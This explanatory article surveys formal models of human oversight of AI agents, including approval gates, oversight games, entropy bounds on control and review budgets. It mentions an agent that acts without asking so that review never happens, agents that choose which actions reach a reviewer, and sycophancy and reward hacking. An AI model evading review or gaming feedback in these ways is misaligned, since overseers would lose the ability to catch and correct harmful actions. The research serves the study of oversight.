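# Information-theoretic and game-theoretic models of human oversight of AI agents

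## What a formal model of human oversight contains

An AI agent is a system that proposes or takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Human oversight means that a person, called the overseer or reviewer, watches what the agent does and can approve, change or stop its actions. Researchers have modeled this mathematically, mostly with tools from information theory (the study of how much one signal can reveal about another) and game theory (the study of decisions whose outcome depends on several parties). These models make explicit what someone must assume before claiming that a given amount of oversight is enough, but they cannot show how real reviewers behave.

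Formal models of human oversight centre on a short sequence in which an agent proposes an action, a person may examine it, and the system then executes, changes or stops it. Much agent software implements this sequence with an approval gate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a gate in which an automatic guard scores each proposal for risk, lets low-risk proposals run and pauses the rest until a person approves or rejects them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) writes the last step as an explicit rule that sends the outside world the agent's original action, a substitute, or a shutdown.

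A formal model of oversight needs a source of proposed actions, a rule for which proposals reach a person, error rates for that person, and costs. Setting the costs requires the most judgement. Turan assigns a cost of 1 to pausing a harmless action, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that the guard should have blocked, and acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio is a choice on which some of the results depend.

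Overseers also do more than review single actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one company, and found at least four kinds of oversight work: configuring the agent beforehand, planning with it, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the product afterwards. An approval gate covers part of the monitoring. Configuration and planning change which proposals arise, so a model that starts from a fixed stream of proposals cannot represent them.

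### Run-time review and training feedback

The mathematics of human oversight depends on when people correct the AI system. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) list three stages, which are design, run time and the later inspection of failures, and note that "human oversight" usually refers to run time. Training feedback differs from a run-time decision, which applies to a single action. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and a training procedure uses their answers to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. This changes the probabilities of all later actions but cannot undo an action already taken.

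Overman and Bayati keep oversight separate from the agent's training. The trained agent stays frozen, and only a thin layer around it learns when to ask for help. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues instead use the penalty for getting caught as a training signal, so an auditor's verdict changes the weights of the audited system.

Real products can use the same human input both to control an agent and to train it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and point out that a user who approves an agent's actions may also be supplying data for its further training. A careless approval lets one bad action through, and it may also teach the agent that such actions are fine.

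### The running case

One example will serve throughout. An agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 5% are harmful. A single reviewer needs two minutes for each action she examines, so she manages 240 in eight hours, a review rate of 24%. She stops 80% of the harmful actions she examines (her catch rate) and, by mistake, 10% of the harmless ones (her false-block rate). Whatever she does not examine runs. If she picks her 240 at random, an average day looks like this:

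| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 |
| Examined | 12 | 228 |
| Stopped | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| Executed | 40.4 | 927.2 |

The figures are illustrative, and the law does not provide better ones. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, but it states no review rate (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). It applies only from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

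Only some of these quantities are easy to observe in a working system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations track, among other things, approvals per hour, the override rate and the detection rate for seeded errors. The reviewer here makes 30 decisions an hour and stops 32.4 of 240 actions, an override rate of 13.5%. Her catch rate cannot be inferred from that figure alone, since someone who stopped 13.5% of actions at random would have the same override rate. To measure the catch rate, an organisation has to add known-bad actions to her queue and count how many she stops.

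The case also makes three simplifying assumptions that matter later. It treats harm as a plain fact about each action, whereas Turan treats the label as a distribution over reviewers who disagree. It holds the catch rate constant all day, although reviewers tire. It also treats the actions as separate from one another. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) drops this last assumption. In its model, an agent works through a sequence of stages, and a person reviews only some of them. Each review covers everything drafted since the previous one, and the feedback can steer later stages. The problem is to choose a review schedule that minimises the sum of the expected loss from misaligned work and the cost of the reviews.

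### Entropy, channels and a coin

Someone flips a fair coin in another room. Before any news arrives, an outsider's uncertainty about the result is one bit. The general measure is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, each with probability p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 5% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, because guessing "tails" is nearly always right. Whether a given action in the running case is harmful has the same entropy as this second coin.

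Now a friend calls out the result of the fair coin over a bad phone line, and 10% of the time the outsider hears the wrong word. Call what the outsider hears Y. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that Y brings:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the outsider knows Y. With a 10% error rate, it is about 0.47 bits, so each call carries about 0.53 bits. The errors remove nearly half the information because the outsider cannot tell which calls are wrong.

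Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that a link can achieve over all ways of choosing its inputs. For a link that flips either symbol with the same probability ε, the capacity is 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) is the entropy of a coin with bias ε. The phone line's capacity is again 0.53 bits, since choosing inputs with a fair coin is already optimal. By Shannon's coding theorem, a sender who encodes a long message across many calls can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below 0.53 bits per call, but not at any rate above it. The theorem assumes that the sender designs a code. Harmful actions are not encoded to help a reviewer detect them, so for her the capacity is better treated as an upper limit than as an achievable rate.

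Suppose next that the outsider passes the word to a third person over a second line just as bad. The two lines together give the wrong answer 18% of the time, and the third person ends up with about 0.32 bits. This is an instance of the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing cannot add information about the source, so no statistics or software applied to what the outsider heard will recover what the first line lost. The inequality assumes that Z depends on the source only through what the outsider heard. A third person who gets a separate call from the room with the coin has a new channel to the source, and the inequality does not place this limit on what the two calls reveal together.

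The same arithmetic applies to the reviewer. There are 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether an action is harmful, and her verdict, with its 80% catch rate and 10% false-block rate, removes about 0.09 of them, a little under a third. Researchers also express training feedback in bits. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts it at roughly one to two bits per human comparison. That is more than ten times the figure for a verdict, but the ratio does not show how many verdicts a comparison is worth, because a comparison gives information about what a person prefers and a verdict about whether a rare event has occurred.

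### Players and payoffs

Game theory applies when participants have a stake in the result, unlike in the coin example. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, the numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. A strategy that chooses between actions at random, with set probabilities, is called a mixed strategy. A reviewer who examines a random 24% of actions is using one.

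Overman and Bayati supply a convenient two-by-two game. For each proposed action the agent either plays, meaning that it acts at once, or asks. At the same moment the overseer either trusts or oversees. Her choice matters only if the agent asks, since she cannot override an agent that plays. For the payoffs, take the cost scheme of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), in which asking has a price, and overseeing has a further price that falls due only when the agent has asked. Let the proposed action do 10 units of damage, let each price be 1, and let an overseer who looks at the action always stop it:

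| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −10 | −10 |
| Agent asks | −11 | −2 |

Each cell holds a single number because both players receive the same payoff. The players in this common-payoff game have no conflict of interest, so they can fail only through a lack of knowledge or coordination.

The agent and the overseer can settle on the damaging outcome even though their interests are identical, because the game has more than one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In one, the agent asks and the overseer oversees, for a shared payoff of −2. In another, the agent plays and the overseer trusts, for a payoff of −10. If only the agent then switches to asking, the payoff falls to −11, and if only the overseer switches to overseeing, it stays at −10.

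If the overseer commits in advance to overseeing every request, and the agent knows this, the agent's best reply is to ask. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and is held to it. Making the commitment binding is difficult. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) includes a variant in which the party that delegates the work commits to payments but not to an inspection policy, so any inspection rate it announces must be credible to the agent.

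The table also assumes that both players know the action is damaging, but often one of them does not. Private information is whatever one player knows and the other cannot observe. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game*, both players have some. Only the human observes the parameter that determines how good each outcome is, and only the agent observes a second parameter, so each chooses without being sure which payoff table applies.

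A small change to the payoffs turns cooperation into conflict. Suppose the agent receives 5 whenever the action goes ahead, whatever the damage, and still loses 1 for asking. Playing earns it 5, while asking earns it 4 if the overseer trusts and −1 if she oversees. The agent therefore plays in either case, and the overseer's commitment no longer affects its choice, because she never sees the actions she promised to check. She would need a power the original game does not give her, such as inspecting unasked or imposing a penalty. In Agarwal and colleagues' usage, a system has an "incentive" toward a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, so the argument does not require an agent with feelings about its payoffs.

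### Three views of where the limit lies

On the first view, the limit on oversight is information. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) models an unreviewed action as passing through a noisy binary channel and a reviewed action as passing through a less noisy one, with a budget that caps how often the better channel is available. The model treats errors as noise and gives the agent no aims. In the running case, this means taking the 5% of harmful actions as given and studying how much 240 imperfect verdicts can reveal or repair.

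In the second view, oversight is limited by the agent's willingness to ask. This view starts from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which an agent unsure of what a person wants can act, wait for her decision or switch itself off. To isolate what would lead an agent to defer, Overman and Bayati do not let the person override an agent that acts without asking. In the running case, the agent's willingness to ask affects which actions reach the reviewer. A random 240 actions contain 12 harmful ones on average, but 240 chosen by the agent could contain nearly all 50 harmful ones, or none.

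Researchers who take the third view think incentives set the limit. Agarwal and colleagues start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. In their model, one AI system is a solver that may produce a persuasive wrong answer, and a second is an auditor that earns a reward for each error it catches and loses reward for each audit and each false alarm. In the running case, the 5% would no longer be constant, because it would depend on how often the reviewer looks and what happens when she finds something. Her 24% may also vary if a reviewer who rarely finds anything has less reason to keep looking.

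## Information limits on control and on human judgement

A reviewer can respond only to differences she can observe. If a harmful action and a harmless one look the same on her screen, she has to treat them the same way, however careful she is. Two theorems about control express this limit as inequalities. They are the strongest argument for the information view of oversight because they hold for any controller, whether a person, a thermostat or a piece of software.

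### The law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described control as a game on a table. A disturbance, D, selects a row. A regulator, R, sees the row and selects a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome, E. The review of a single action fits into such a table:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Action is harmful | wrong decision | right decision |
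| Action is harmless | right decision | wrong decision |

Ashby modelled regulation as a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell. He assumed that no outcome occurs twice in the same column. A regulator who always gives the same response, like a reviewer who approves everything, therefore lets all the variation in the disturbances through to the outcomes. With r disturbances and c responses, even the best regulator leaves at least r/c different outcomes, because each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance. For example, three responses to twelve disturbances can at best limit the result to four outcomes. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety" and named it the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable states.

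He also proved a version in terms of entropy. The assumption about columns becomes the condition that, once R is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). One can add up the joint entropy of D and R in either order:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

Putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right-hand side larger:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R)

That right-hand side is now the joint entropy of R and E, which is at most H(R) + H(E). Rearranging gives the law:

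H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

If the disturbance fully determines the response, H(R|D) is zero, and the entropy of the outcomes is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the entropy of the responses.

With human reviewers, H(R|D) is rarely zero. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* (Heylighen and Joslyn, Principia Cybernetica Web) interprets this term as the regulator's ignorance of which action suits a given disturbance. If a reviewer approves or stops by tossing a fair coin, H(R) is one bit, but H(R|D) is also one bit, so the two cancel. Since H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between disturbance and response, one can also write the law as H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R), which shows that responses can reduce the uncertainty only if they depend on the disturbance.

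Ashby pointed out that his law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment. It concerns the ways a table can be arranged, so no new device will overturn it. For the same reason, the law cannot be used to determine whether a particular table describes a particular case of oversight.

### What a bit of information buys a controller

Decades later two physicists reached a similar limit from thermodynamics. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compared a controller that acts without looking at the system, which engineers call open-loop control, with one that measures the system and responds, which they call closed-loop control. A hand brake works open-loop and a thermostat closed-loop. Let ΔH be the fall in the system's entropy, X the system's initial state and C the state of the controller. Then

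ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

where ΔH(open) is the largest fall that any open-loop control achieves. Each bit that the controller gathers lowers the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what control without information can do. For the proof, Touchette and Lloyd embed the system and its controller in a larger closed system whose total entropy cannot change. Within it, the only thing that lets a closed-loop controller do better is its initial correlation with the system, and I(X;C) measures that correlation.

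Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. A controller that knows the bit can always set it to 0, which removes all of its entropy, but one that doesn't know the bit can't make it any more predictable. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, restates the same bound as a minimum requirement. To remove n more bits of entropy than the best open-loop controller, a closed-loop controller must gather at least n bits of information.

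The review table has the same structure as this example, because changing the verdict from "approve" to "stop" makes a right decision wrong and a wrong one right. In the running case, there are 0.286 bits of uncertainty about each action, and the reviewer's verdict removes 0.089 of them. By either theorem, at least 0.197 bits of uncertainty must remain about whether the decision was right.

Her actual result is well above that minimum. In every 1,000 actions she examines, she misses 10 harmful ones and stops 95 harmless ones, an error rate of 10.5%, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.48 bits. Approving everything would produce only 50 errors and an entropy of 0.286 bits. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and neither theorem accounts for the cost of each error. Entropy therefore ranks her reviews below approving everything, which is absurd if a missed harm costs much more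 than a needless stop. At the lower of Turan's two costs for a missed harmful action, 5 against 1 for a needless stop, her reviews cut the total cost from 250 to 145.

The open-loop term can account for all of the reduction in entropy. If the only outcome of interest is whether harm occurs, a gate that rejects every action reduces uncertainty about that outcome to zero without any information. The information limit matters in oversight only because people also want harmless actions to go ahead. Low entropy does not imply safety, since an agent that does harm every time has an entropy of zero. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control and say that control requires more.

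### Requisite variety in recent work on AI

Several papers from 2026 apply Ashby's law to AI agents, though not all of them treat the same thing as the regulator. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as the regulator and its environment as the source of disturbances. It requires the agent to have enough distinguishable outputs and enough distinguishable internal states, because the smaller of the two numbers limits its control. The distinction is just as useful for a human overseer. An overseer who can choose "approve" or "stop" has enough outputs for a yes-or-no question about harm, but she may have too few distinguishable internal states to choose between them.

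*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. The other three are the ability to set goals, sufficient alignment between the goals of a system's parts, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Variety in the paper's sense includes how often a system can intervene and whether its decisions use the power it has, so a stop button adds little if nobody presses it in time.

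A much stronger conclusion appears in Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a scheme for governing agents in companies. They hold that human oversight without technical help "fails mathematically, not managerially", and support this with the requirement that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where A is the agents' behaviour and O the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore meets the requirement, including one who is asleep, for whom both sides are zero. An inequality that always holds cannot show that anything fails.

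Their other condition, which can fail, requires human variety multiplied by a gain G to match the agents' variety at peak load. The gain comes from measures such as automatic triage and summaries. Telukunta and colleagues argue that the agents' variety grows combinatorially while human variety stays fixed. How alarming this is depends on the unit used to measure variety. Ten agents with eight possible states each have about a billion joint states, which is 30 bits. Twenty such agents have about a billion times as many states, but only 60 bits. Going from ten to twenty agents would therefore require about a billion times the gain if variety is measured in states, but only twice the gain if it is measured in bits.

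*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) uses bits and arrives at a far milder requirement. In its model, an oversight gate must cover the diversity of behaviour that a system actually shows, given by log₂(1 + MS), where M is the size of the task space and S, between 0 and 1, is capability. The upper bound on the resources the gate needs then grows with log₂(1 + M). A system with 1,000 tasks needs a gate of about 10 bits, and one with a million tasks needs about 20. Halving the capability of the smaller system reduces the requirement by about one bit. Li and Lu conclude that a system's scope, which is a product decision, affects how hard it is to oversee more than its capability does.

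Li and Lu's model also contains a threshold. Once the gate no longer covers all of the system's behaviour, the supervisory apparatus itself starts to lose effectiveness, and under some conditions it collapses instead of falling behind gradually. Rebuilding it then takes far more resources than maintaining it would have. The result is conceptual, and the logarithm that keeps the oversight burden low is an assumption about behaviour, which Li and Lu present as open to refutation. The formula counts tasks, so it leaves out any additional ways a more capable agent may find to do harm within one task.

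### Human judgement as a channel

The same kind of limit applies when people's answers train a model instead of controlling a gate. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, describes feedback as a cascade:

U → H → Y

U is what people truly want in a given context, H is the judgement they form, and Y is the signal they give, such as a rating. (H(·) denotes entropy.) The learner sees Y and the context but never H. For example, someone may value an honest summary for half a dozen reasons, reduce them to a feeling that answer A is better, and click on A. The steps from U to H and from H to Y each have a capacity, and by the data processing inequality, Y carries no more information about U than the smaller capacity allows. Let C be this limit in bits, averaged over contexts. Cao suspects that forming the judgement is usually the step with the smaller capacity.

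To turn C into an error rate, Cao assumes M equally likely targets, each with its own suitable action. Losses range from 0 to 1. The action suited to the true target has a loss of at most ε, and an action suited to any other target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. The learner must infer the true target from Y.

Before any feedback, the uncertainty is log₂ M bits. Feedback removes at most C, so at least log₂ M − C bits remain. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits how much can remain if the learner guesses wrongly with probability P. Someone who knows the guess needs at most one bit to learn whether it is right. Only when it is wrong, which happens with probability P, does he need up to log₂ M further bits to learn the true target. So

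log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + P log₂ M

and therefore P ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. Each wrong guess has a loss of at least ε + Δ, which gives Cao's bound on the average loss, or risk:

Risk ≥ (ε + Δ)(1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

When the right-hand side is negative, the bound is simply zero.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible targets, the feedback carries 4 bits, and the loss is 0 for the right action and 1 for any other, so that M = 1,024, C = 4, ε = 0 and Δ = 1. Since log₂ M = 10, the risk is at least 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, and no learner, however large, can be right more than half the time with this feedback. This lower limit on the error rate is called an error floor. Lowering it to 0.1 would require 8 bits of feedback, or 17 bits with about a million targets. Cao infers that serving many different value systems takes proportionally richer feedback.

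How close a learner can come to the floor depends on what information about the target the 4 bits contain. A signal that identifies the right target half the time and a random wrong one otherwise carries almost exactly 4 bits, and a learner that follows it is wrong 50% of the time. A signal that always identifies which of 16 equal groups contains the right target, out of 1,024 targets in total, also carries 4 bits, but the learner still has to guess among 64 targets and is wrong 98% of the time.

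### Whether more labels help

Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot cross the bound if capacity and the number of targets are fixed. This is correct in the theorem's setting, where the learner receives one signal about each target and additional data concern other targets. The size of the dataset therefore does not appear in the formula.

The conclusion does not hold for many independent labels on the same target. If n people judge the same case with independent errors, their labels together can carry up to nC bits. In the example, two labels lower the floor from 0.5 to 0.1, and three remove it. Cao's own analysis of the training data allows for this growth, since there the total information about all the targets can rise in proportion to the number of samples. One could treat all n labels as a single signal Y, but then C would grow with n.

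Even when the floor disappears, the labels may not identify the target. With the signal that is right half the time, three labels identify the target only about 63% of the time, and ten do so about 99%. With the signal that names one of 16 groups, every label after the first repeats it, so more labels do not help.

Whether extra labels help also depends on where the information is lost. Asking one person to rate the same answer ten times may remove data-entry errors, but all ten ratings come from one judgement H, so they cannot contain more information about U than H does. Asking ten people helps if they misjudge in different ways. If they share a blind spot, because they had the same training or see the same misleading screen, the extra labels repeat the same error. The theorem does not account for how independent the labels are, which matters in practice.

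Cao pairs the lower bound on the risk with an upper bound from PAC-Bayes, a family of results that relate a model's error on training data to its error on new data. The same C limits one term of the upper bound. Cao uses the two bounds to explain two familiar faults of trained models, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). In this explanation, once a model has extracted the useful signal, further training fits the quirks of the raters. The mathematics is consistent with this mechanism but does not show that it causes the faults, and the two bounds apply to the same risk only if their conditions on the data and the loss match.

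### An error floor and the signals that remove it

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) seeks a lower bound on the error of any learner that depends on human signals, whether these are labels, rankings or written text. The theorem's three main assumptions are that all information about the true target reaches the learner through people, that training finds the best possible fit to the human signal, and that the models with the best fit are worse on the true target than the best available model by some gap γ > 0. Under these assumptions, the learner's excess error never falls below γ, even with unlimited data.

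The third assumption already contains the conclusion, and the proof only extends the gap to the limit of infinite data. The difficult part is showing when a gap exists. Random mistakes don't necessarily create one. If annotators randomly give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time, the right answer is still more common, and a learner with enough examples will learn it.

A more informative argument in the paper concerns cases where two different truths lead people to give the same answers. The learner can then do no better than to guess the likelier truth, so if the two have probabilities p and 1 − p, its probability of error is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. This lower bound follows from a concrete premise. Rodriguez Dominguez derives lower bounds in six mathematical frameworks, and not all of them are as sound. According to one result, any human bias that varies between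 policies makes people prefer a policy that is strictly worse than the best one. This claim is too strong, because people still prefer the best policy if the bias happens to favour it.

The theorem's constructive counterpart is that an additional signal can lower the floor if it contains information about the target that the human signal lacks, and removes the floor if it determines the target completely. Running a program to see whether it works can provide such a signal. Rodriguez Dominguez tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution from a small language model. A score based only on the human signal picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.8% when a check of the final answer received a quarter of the weight, to 98.3% at half the weight, and to 100% at three quarters.

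On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the extra signal recorded whether the code passed its tests. Used alone, it gave 100%, against 48.1% for the "human" signal, a model trained to judge style. An equal mixture of the two also gave 48.1%. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how the scores were rescaled before mixing, but the result still shows that the rule for combining signals can cancel the benefit of a perfect one.

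In both experiments the extra signal was the correct answer itself, or a direct record of correctness, so perfect accuracy was certain from the start. They confirm that the arithmetic works, and they leave open how much an ordinary test, which misses some faults, would add to an ordinary reviewer. (For the same reason, an AI assistant raises a reviewer's limit only if it brings her information that she does not have.)

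The experiment on real human preferences is harder to interpret. Three models trained on human comparisons alone picked the answer that people preferred in 39.9% to 44.1% of held-out pairs, and adding a score from a small language model raised this to between 44.0% and 46.5%. Random guessing would get 50%, so something other than a limit on human supervision probably lowered the models' accuracy. When the training set grew to 8,000 pairs, all three did slightly better with the human labels alone than with the labels and the score combined.

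### Bandwidth, evidence and understanding

A much-cited estimate from Zheng and Meister's survey, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. This estimate alone may not be enough to conclude that people are too slow a channel for AI agents. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that it measures how much uncertainty about the result of a task a person removes per second. For a typist, it includes the choice of key but not the force of the keystroke.

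The figure is contested, and Jiang considers it an open question whether faster thought underlies the slow behaviour. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report rates of about 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, and consider such estimates accurate to within about an order of magnitude.

That accuracy is enough for the running case. At 10 bits per second, the reviewer can handle about 1,200 bits in her two minutes, and the question of harm contains less than a third of a bit. Even if the true rate were one bit per second, she could handle 120 bits, about 400 times what the question contains. The bandwidth of her behaviour therefore cannot explain why her catch rate stays at 80%.

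Ashby set his readers an exercise with the same lesson. An insect's optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits per second, and the insect faces ten dangers, any of which may be present in a given second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits per second, and specifying which dangers are present takes at most 10. Even with this spare capacity, the insect cannot defend itself against a predator that none of its fibres respond to.

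A reviewer may lack the information she needs to judge an action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, which is a value the agent passes to a command. For example, the plan may be to delete temporary files, while the command names the wrong folder. If the user sees only the plan, her verdict depends on the command only through the plan, so by the data processing inequality she cannot work out the folder's name from it, however carefully she reads.

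Other evidence is on the screen but hard to use. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an overseer has to maintain a mental model of a large and mixed stream of information while the agent runs. Reading speed matters indirectly here, because it limits how quickly she can find the relevant evidence. At the 238 words per minute that Xie and Alanwar cite for non-fiction, she can read about 480 words in two minutes, but a 10,000-word log would take her 42 minutes to read in full, even if only one line in it matters.

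Better evidence and more speed have different effects. Suppose clearer evidence raised the reviewer's catch rate to 95% and lowered her false-block rate to 2%, with no change in her pace. Each verdict would then supply 0.204 bits, and her 240 daily reviews would yield 49 bits instead of 21. Doubling her pace at the old error rates would yield only 43 bits a day. But the faster reviewer would stop an average of 19.2 harmful actions a day, against 11.4 for the better-informed one, because she would review twice as many actions. She would also stop about 46 harmless actions a day, against 5 for the better-informed reviewer. The value of each review and the number of reviews are separate limits, and Azevedo's channel with a review budget models the limit on the number.

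### Which variety an overseer has to match

Most of what an agent does has no bearing on safety, so an overseer may not have to keep up with everything the agent can do, even though Ashby's law seems to demand it. An agent that chooses among a million equally likely actions has about 20 bits of variety, but the reviewer in the running case has to resolve only 0.286 bits of uncertainty about whether an action is harmful. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that agents themselves work in a compressed space of task-relevant distinctions and turn to the full space only when the compressed one proves insufficient.

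The law already allows for this. Ashby extended it to tables in which the same outcome occurs several times in a column, so that some disturbances make no difference even if the regulator does nothing. The extension subtracts a further term, K:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

K can also stand for passive protection. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blow harmless, with the fencer, who has no armour and must watch his opponent closely. Having an agent work on a copy of the data, with backups, provides protection similar to a shell, so its overseer does not have to catch as much. The objection therefore defeats any argument that human oversight must fail because agents can do so many different things.

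The reviewer's task is larger than 0.286 bits suggests, because that number measures only the answer. To reach it, someone still has to sort a million possible actions into harmful and harmless ones. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to audits of agents, and presents this as an application, not a proof. It sets out what such sorting requires: an overseer can regulate a condition only if the condition is measurable, a channel senses it, a decision rule uses it, and an intervention follows from the rule.

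A command that deletes a folder may remove temporary files or the only copy of a customer's records, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the command alone. The organisation could check whether the folder has a backup, show the result next to the command, instruct the reviewer to stop the deletion of any folder without a backup, and have the gate hold the command until she decides. The result adds one bit to her screen, and it can be more useful for her decision than the other 480 words she has time to read.

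## Reviewing only some of an agent's decisions

Better evidence improves each verdict, but the reviewer in the running case still examines only 24% of the agent's actions. Many users choose partial review. An Anthropic study found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience (covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). Researchers use models of partial review to calculate what quality a given, limited number of reviews can support and which actions a person should see.

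### A channel with a review budget

Azevedo treats each task as one use of a noisy channel that carries a single bit, and an error flips that bit. Let a be the agent's raw accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right before correction, and let c be the reviewer's catch rate. An unreviewed output is wrong with probability ε₀ = 1 − a. A reviewed output is wrong only if the agent errs and the reviewer misses the error, so its probability of error is ε₁ = (1 − a)(1 − c).

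A person reviews each task with probability r, the review rate, and a log records whether she did. Call the log entry A. Someone who reads both the output Y and the log learns this much about the input X:

I(X;Y,A) = I(X;A) + I(X;Y|A)

The reviews fall at random, so the log entry alone reveals nothing about the input, and I(X;A) is zero. The other term is an average over reviewed and unreviewed tasks. Since a link that flips a bit with probability ε carries at most 1 − H(ε) bits, the capacity is

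C(r) = (1 − r)[1 − H(ε₀)] + r[1 − H(ε₁)]

With a raw accuracy of 0.55 and a catch rate of 0.65, an unreviewed output carries 0.007 bits and a reviewed one carries 0.37. Reviewing half the tasks gives 0.19 bits per task. Capacity rises linearly with the review rate, so the best policy is to use the whole review budget.

The theorem assumes that every task has the same chance of review, regardless of its content or the results of earlier reviews. It also assumes that errors on different tasks are independent. Azevedo does not solve the case of a reviewer who finds one error and then checks the next few actions more closely.

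Errors in agents' work often depend on one another. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. This dependence can help a reviewer who samples actions at random. If one mistaken belief leads to ten harmful actions, and she has a 24% chance of examining each action and an 80% chance of stopping each one she examines, she stops at least one of them 88% of the time. This holds only if her verdicts are independent. If the early mistake makes all ten actions look reasonable, she may approve every one she sees.

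### What the capacity says about quality

As with the phone line, reaching the capacity requires a code, with an encoder at one end and a decoder at the other. In a workplace, the encoder would be someone who spreads each question redundantly over many submissions to the agent. The decoder would reconstruct the right answers from a batch of partly wrong outputs, giving more weight to the reviewed ones. Asking the agent the same question five times and taking the majority answer is a crude version of this, and it fails when the agent makes the same mistake each time. Most workplaces have neither, because they use each output directly.

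This affects how much review the model requires. Azevedo relates capacity to quality by treating a target accuracy p as achievable if 1 − H(1 − p) is below C(r). In the example above, a target of 80% requires 0.278 bits, and the channel reaches that capacity at a review rate of about 74%. Counting errors instead gives a review rate of 85%. The 74% figure depends on a decoder that uses the log to give reviewed outputs more weight. Without the log, reviewed and unreviewed outputs merge into one channel with an average error rate, and the capacity condition also gives 85%. The 85% figure is the relevant one for work that goes into use one output at a time.

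### The coverage rule

The count that gives 85% needs no information theory. Without review, a share a of the outputs is right. Review reaches a share r of the remaining 1 − a and repairs a share c of what it reaches, so the final accuracy is a + r(1 − a)c. Requiring this to be at least p gives

r ≥ (p − a) / ((1 − a)c)

In Azevedo's example, the agent gets 55 of every 100 outputs right, and the target is 80. Reviewing all 100 would fix 65% of the 45 errors, or 29.25. Reaching the target takes only 25 fixes, so it is enough to review about 85% of the outputs (25/29.25).

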